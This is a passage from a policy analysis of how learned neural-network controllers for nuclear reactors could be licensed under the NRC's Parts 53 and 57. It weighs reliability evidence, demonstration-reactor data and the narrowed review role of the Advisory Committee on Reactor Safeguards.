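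The proposed Appendix T would be a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. A company could match its quality assurance to each component's contribution to safety and risk, and draw on international standards that other industries also use. This might let a plant buy a network from an AI company that has never run a nuclear quality programme. However, the NRC would inspect suppliers mainly in response to problems such as reported defects or allegations. A gap in a network's training data may cause no visible problem for years, so an inspection prompted by a defect report could come too late.

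The proposal would also change 50.59, the older test for plant changes. Licensees could use numerical results from a PRA to show that a change increases risk no more than minimally. Retraining the network raised the invented backup loop's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.22. The company might then not need approval for that change if it could justify the 0.22 and show that the plant's overall risk barely rises.

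Another provision would set frequency thresholds so that analysts could ignore extremely unlikely starting faults. This would rarely help with a learned controller's wrong actions, because the company would first have to show that those actions are that unlikely.

If these provisions become final largely as proposed, Part 53 will lose much of its advantage for AI. The main advantages left would be the lighter operator licensing for self-reliant plants and a rule that starts from the three equipment classes.

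#### Part 57

The NRC proposed Part 57 on 1 May 2026 for microreactors and other reactors whose accidents could do little harm. It was still a proposal in October, when the NRC mentioned it in another rule. Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute writes in a slide presentation, *New Regulatory Frameworks* (2026), that a reactor would qualify if an accident caused a dose of no more than 1 rem in areas open to the public and the reactor held no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

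The applicant could meet the dose limit by analyzing either the worst severe release or a "maximum credible accident". If the worst release that physics allows would give someone nearby 0.6 rem whatever the controller does, the reactor qualifies, and the applicant doesn't need to know how often the network fails. But if that release would give 3 rem, the applicant has to argue that any accident giving more than 1 rem is not credible. If the network is what prevents such accidents, the applicant again needs evidence of its reliability.

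Part 57 would permit autonomous operation for reactors that need no operator action, and load following with suitable automated controls or a qualified operator. Because it also would not require a PRA, it is the most favorable of the four routes for a learned controller on a reactor small enough to qualify. The NRC asked companies how they intend to use remote and autonomous operation so that it could write further guidance. Kaufman reports in *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* that several microreactor developers plan to use Part 57. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organization that supports nuclear power, told Kaufman that Part 57's dose limit makes it "inherently more restrictive" than Part 53, so many designs would not qualify.

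Part 53 also suits a network that stays the same. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), one application could cover any number of reactors of "essentially the same design". If each reactor retrained its network on its own data, the company might struggle to show that the reactors still shared a design. Facemire also rates the framework's tolerance for design changes as low.

A fleet with one frozen network would at least gather operating experience quickly. If 50 identical reactors ran for a year without a serious control error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate would be 3/50, or 0.06 per reactor-year. One reactor would need 50 years to provide the same evidence. However, every reactor would share any flaw in the network, so an error at one could force the company to shut down all 50. The bound is also valid only if the reactors meet a representative range of conditions,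 which a fleet running steadily at full power would not.

### Could demonstration reactors supply the missing data?

Under the October 2026 rule, applicants may cite a prior authorization by the Department of Energy or the Department of War as evidence that a design can perform its safety functions. This could supply some of the operating data that first-of-a-kind reactors lack. The rule adds this option to the demonstration requirement in Section 53.440(a)(1) and to its equivalent in Part 50. The proposed Part 57 has a similar provision. Demonstration data is therefore no reason to prefer Part 53.

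The applicant must still meet all the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule also requires applicants to address changes in how the design functions and in its safety assumptions, which will probably include any retraining after the demonstration. Under the 2025 executive order behind the rule, the NRC is supposed to focus only on new risks, not those the other department already addressed. That could work well for a pressure vessel, but it would be risky for a network unless the department had examined the network itself, since a reactor's other equipment can keep it running safely for months even if the network is flawed.

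A test planned by Radiant, a microreactor company, shows how much such data might be worth. Radiant's reactor will go to DOME, a Department of Energy test facility in Idaho, and the final step is to run it for 150 hours without operator intervention, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. The society does not report that any of the control is learned. If a company ran a learned power controller for 150 hours without a serious error, the upper bound on its error rate would be 3/150, or 0.02 per hour, about 175 errors a year. A full year without a serious error would reduce the bound to three a year. A 150-hour test is a good way to find wiring and software faults, but it is weak evidence of reliability.

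The data would be more useful if the company deliberately staged faults. Suppose it stopped the main pumps 30 times at a demonstration reactor, under varied conditions, and the network started the backup loop correctly every time. The upper bound on the network's failure probability would then be about 0.1, which is low enough for the learned controller in the invented plant. A few weeks of well-chosen tests could therefore support a modest claim for a controller in the middle class. A protection system would require about 30,000 such tests, so the demonstration reactor would serve mainly to check the simulator.

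Military reactors could provide longer records. When the rule was still a proposal, Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026) noted that data from Army and Air Force microreactors could support commercial licensing of the same design. However, a reactor on a military base may operate quite differently from one that follows demand on a commercial grid. The new rule does not directly help with the July 2026 test at Purdue's PUR-1, because the NRC itself licenses that research reactor and there is no authorization from another department to cite. A company could still submit the results as ordinary test evidence.

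### The case for Part 53

Supporters of the rule mostly care about reactors rather than AI, but some of their arguments also apply to AI. Both newcleo and Facemire emphasize that the rule removes the need for many exemptions. A developer with an unusual reactor and a learned controller would therefore have more time and money to make the case for the controller, which it will have to do under any framework.

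Facemire thinks Part 53 offers everything the Licensing Modernization Project offers under the older rules, and more. One advantage is a smaller set of technical specifications. With fewer of these limits, a retrained network is less likely to require a licence amendment. Facemire also praises the freedom to change a manufacturing licence without prior NRC approval if the change passes the tests in Section 53.1550. A vendor could use this to put an improved network in later units from the same factory.

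According to Facemire, the final rule also dropped draft wording, which NRC staff had defended in 2024, that required "two independent physical mechanisms" to prevent a chain reaction in reactors fuelled at the factory. The text no longer specifies physical mechanisms, but the NRC would not necessarily accept a learned system in their place.

The financial case is uncertain. A 2023 analysis of an earlier draft of the rule estimated that the industry and the NRC would together save $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant, according to Nucleation Capital (2026), an investment firm. The Breakthrough Institute points out that the ADVANCE Act also offers an award to cover the licensing costs of the first applicant to complete the process. The estimate and the award both concern the whole plant. A company that spent a year disputing a network's reliability could easily lose some of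 the saving, and might also lose the award to a faster applicant.

### The case against

The main objection to Part 53 is that nobody has tried it. Facemire advises companies to avoid Part 53 if they need near-term certainty or do not yet have enough safety analysis to understand their risks. The first applicant to include a learned controller would be testing a new rule and a new kind of component at once. If the review went badly, it would be hard to tell whether the rule or the controller was the cause. A cautious company might prefer to use Part 53 with conventional controls first, then add the learned controller once the NRC had accepted the plant's overall risk analysis.

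Approvals are also hard to move between frameworks. The Breakthrough Institute notes that a Part 53 applicant may not directly cite NRC approvals issued under Parts 50 and 52, although the applicant can reuse the technical information. If the NRC approved a learned controller at a Part 50 plant, a Part 53 applicant with the same controller would have to make the safety case again. This matters more for AI than for most equipment because the first few approvals will be nearly the only precedents.

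Others object that the analysis is vague and costly. In *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects that applicants will need well-developed risk metrics and will have to maintain their risk analysis throughout the plant's life. The guidance on alternatives to PRA was still an early draft in June 2026. Facemire believes those alternatives should allow an analysis built on a worst-case accident, but the NRC told commenters that worst-case calculations could not be the whole risk analysis. A developer hoping to use such an analysis to avoid estimating a failure probability should find out whether the NRC would accept it before designing the plant around it.

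Many critics in the industry still find Part 53 too burdensome, though less so than the draft. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* (2025) reported broad agreement that the draft needed revision on major topics. Facemire regrets that the final rule did not make the requirement for defence in depth more flexible. Caroline DeWitte, co-founder of the reactor company Oklo, similarly complained to Kaufman that the NRC's traditional approach forces designers to assume that even passive safety features can fail. This strictness is more defensible for a learned component, because a network's behaviour outside its training data is not well understood, unlike the physics of metal expanding as it heats up.

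Critics on the other side mostly worry about the NRC's reforms as a whole. Kaufman reports fears that the agency is endangering safety by moving too fast, and quotes an unnamed official who told ProPublica that it was hard to know whether the agency was removing unnecessary processes or making the public less safe. Complaints that Part 53 itself is too lax come mainly from people who commented on the draft, some of whom wanted lower dose limits or stricter medical standards for operators. Paul Dickman, a former chief of staff to an NRC chair, is not worried, because "you still have to prove your point on safety."

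Dickman is right about the text of the rule, but what counts as proof is much less settled for a neural network than for a pump, particularly in the middle class. The quality of the review therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewers understand machine learning and have time to ask hard questions. This makes the worry about haste more justified for learned components than for most of the plant. The uncertainty also burdens applicants, because a company that cannot tell what evidence will satisfy the reviewers may have to prepare far more than they need. Published examples of acceptable evidence would help with both problems.

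### Who else would check a learned system?

In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule that limits the work of its independent expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to safety-significant matters, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Those matters include "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. Committee chairman Greg Halnon supported the rule, saying it reflected the committee's mission.

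A first learned protection system would almost certainly qualify for review, since it would be both new and important to safety. A learned controller in the middle class probably would too, because the rule limits the committee's reports to safety-significant equipment, which includes that class by definition. With fewer routine matters, the committee might examine such a system more closely. A diagnostic tool or a controller in the lowest class would normally fall outside the committee's scope, which seems reasonable as long as the company has classified it correctly.

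Learned systems added after the first licence are more likely to avoid review by the committee. The law requires it to review construction permits and operating licences for power reactors, but it reviews licence amendments only if the Commission refers them. A company could license a plant with conventional controls and add a learned system later by amendment, or without an amendment if the change passed the tests in Section 53.1550. The new rule also ends automatic committee reviews of licence renewals, according to Gayed. By the time it renews its licence, a plant might have replaced much of its control software.

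For factory-built reactors, the rule pairs the committee's review with the manufacturing licence, so that later site applications do not reopen settled design questions. The committee would therefore examine a network before any of the reactors had run commercially, when there was least evidence about it. The NRC could ask for another review if operating data revealed a problem, but someone would have to notice it and refer it.

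The committee will also lose some of its power to raise general questions about AI. Until now it could start its own generic studies and require the Commission to respond within 90 days to its recommendations for new rules. Under the new rule, it needs the Commission's approval to start such a study. If several companies each proposed a small, unremarkable learned component, the committee could no longer decide by itself to investigate whether the components shared a weakness, such as training on the same simulator.
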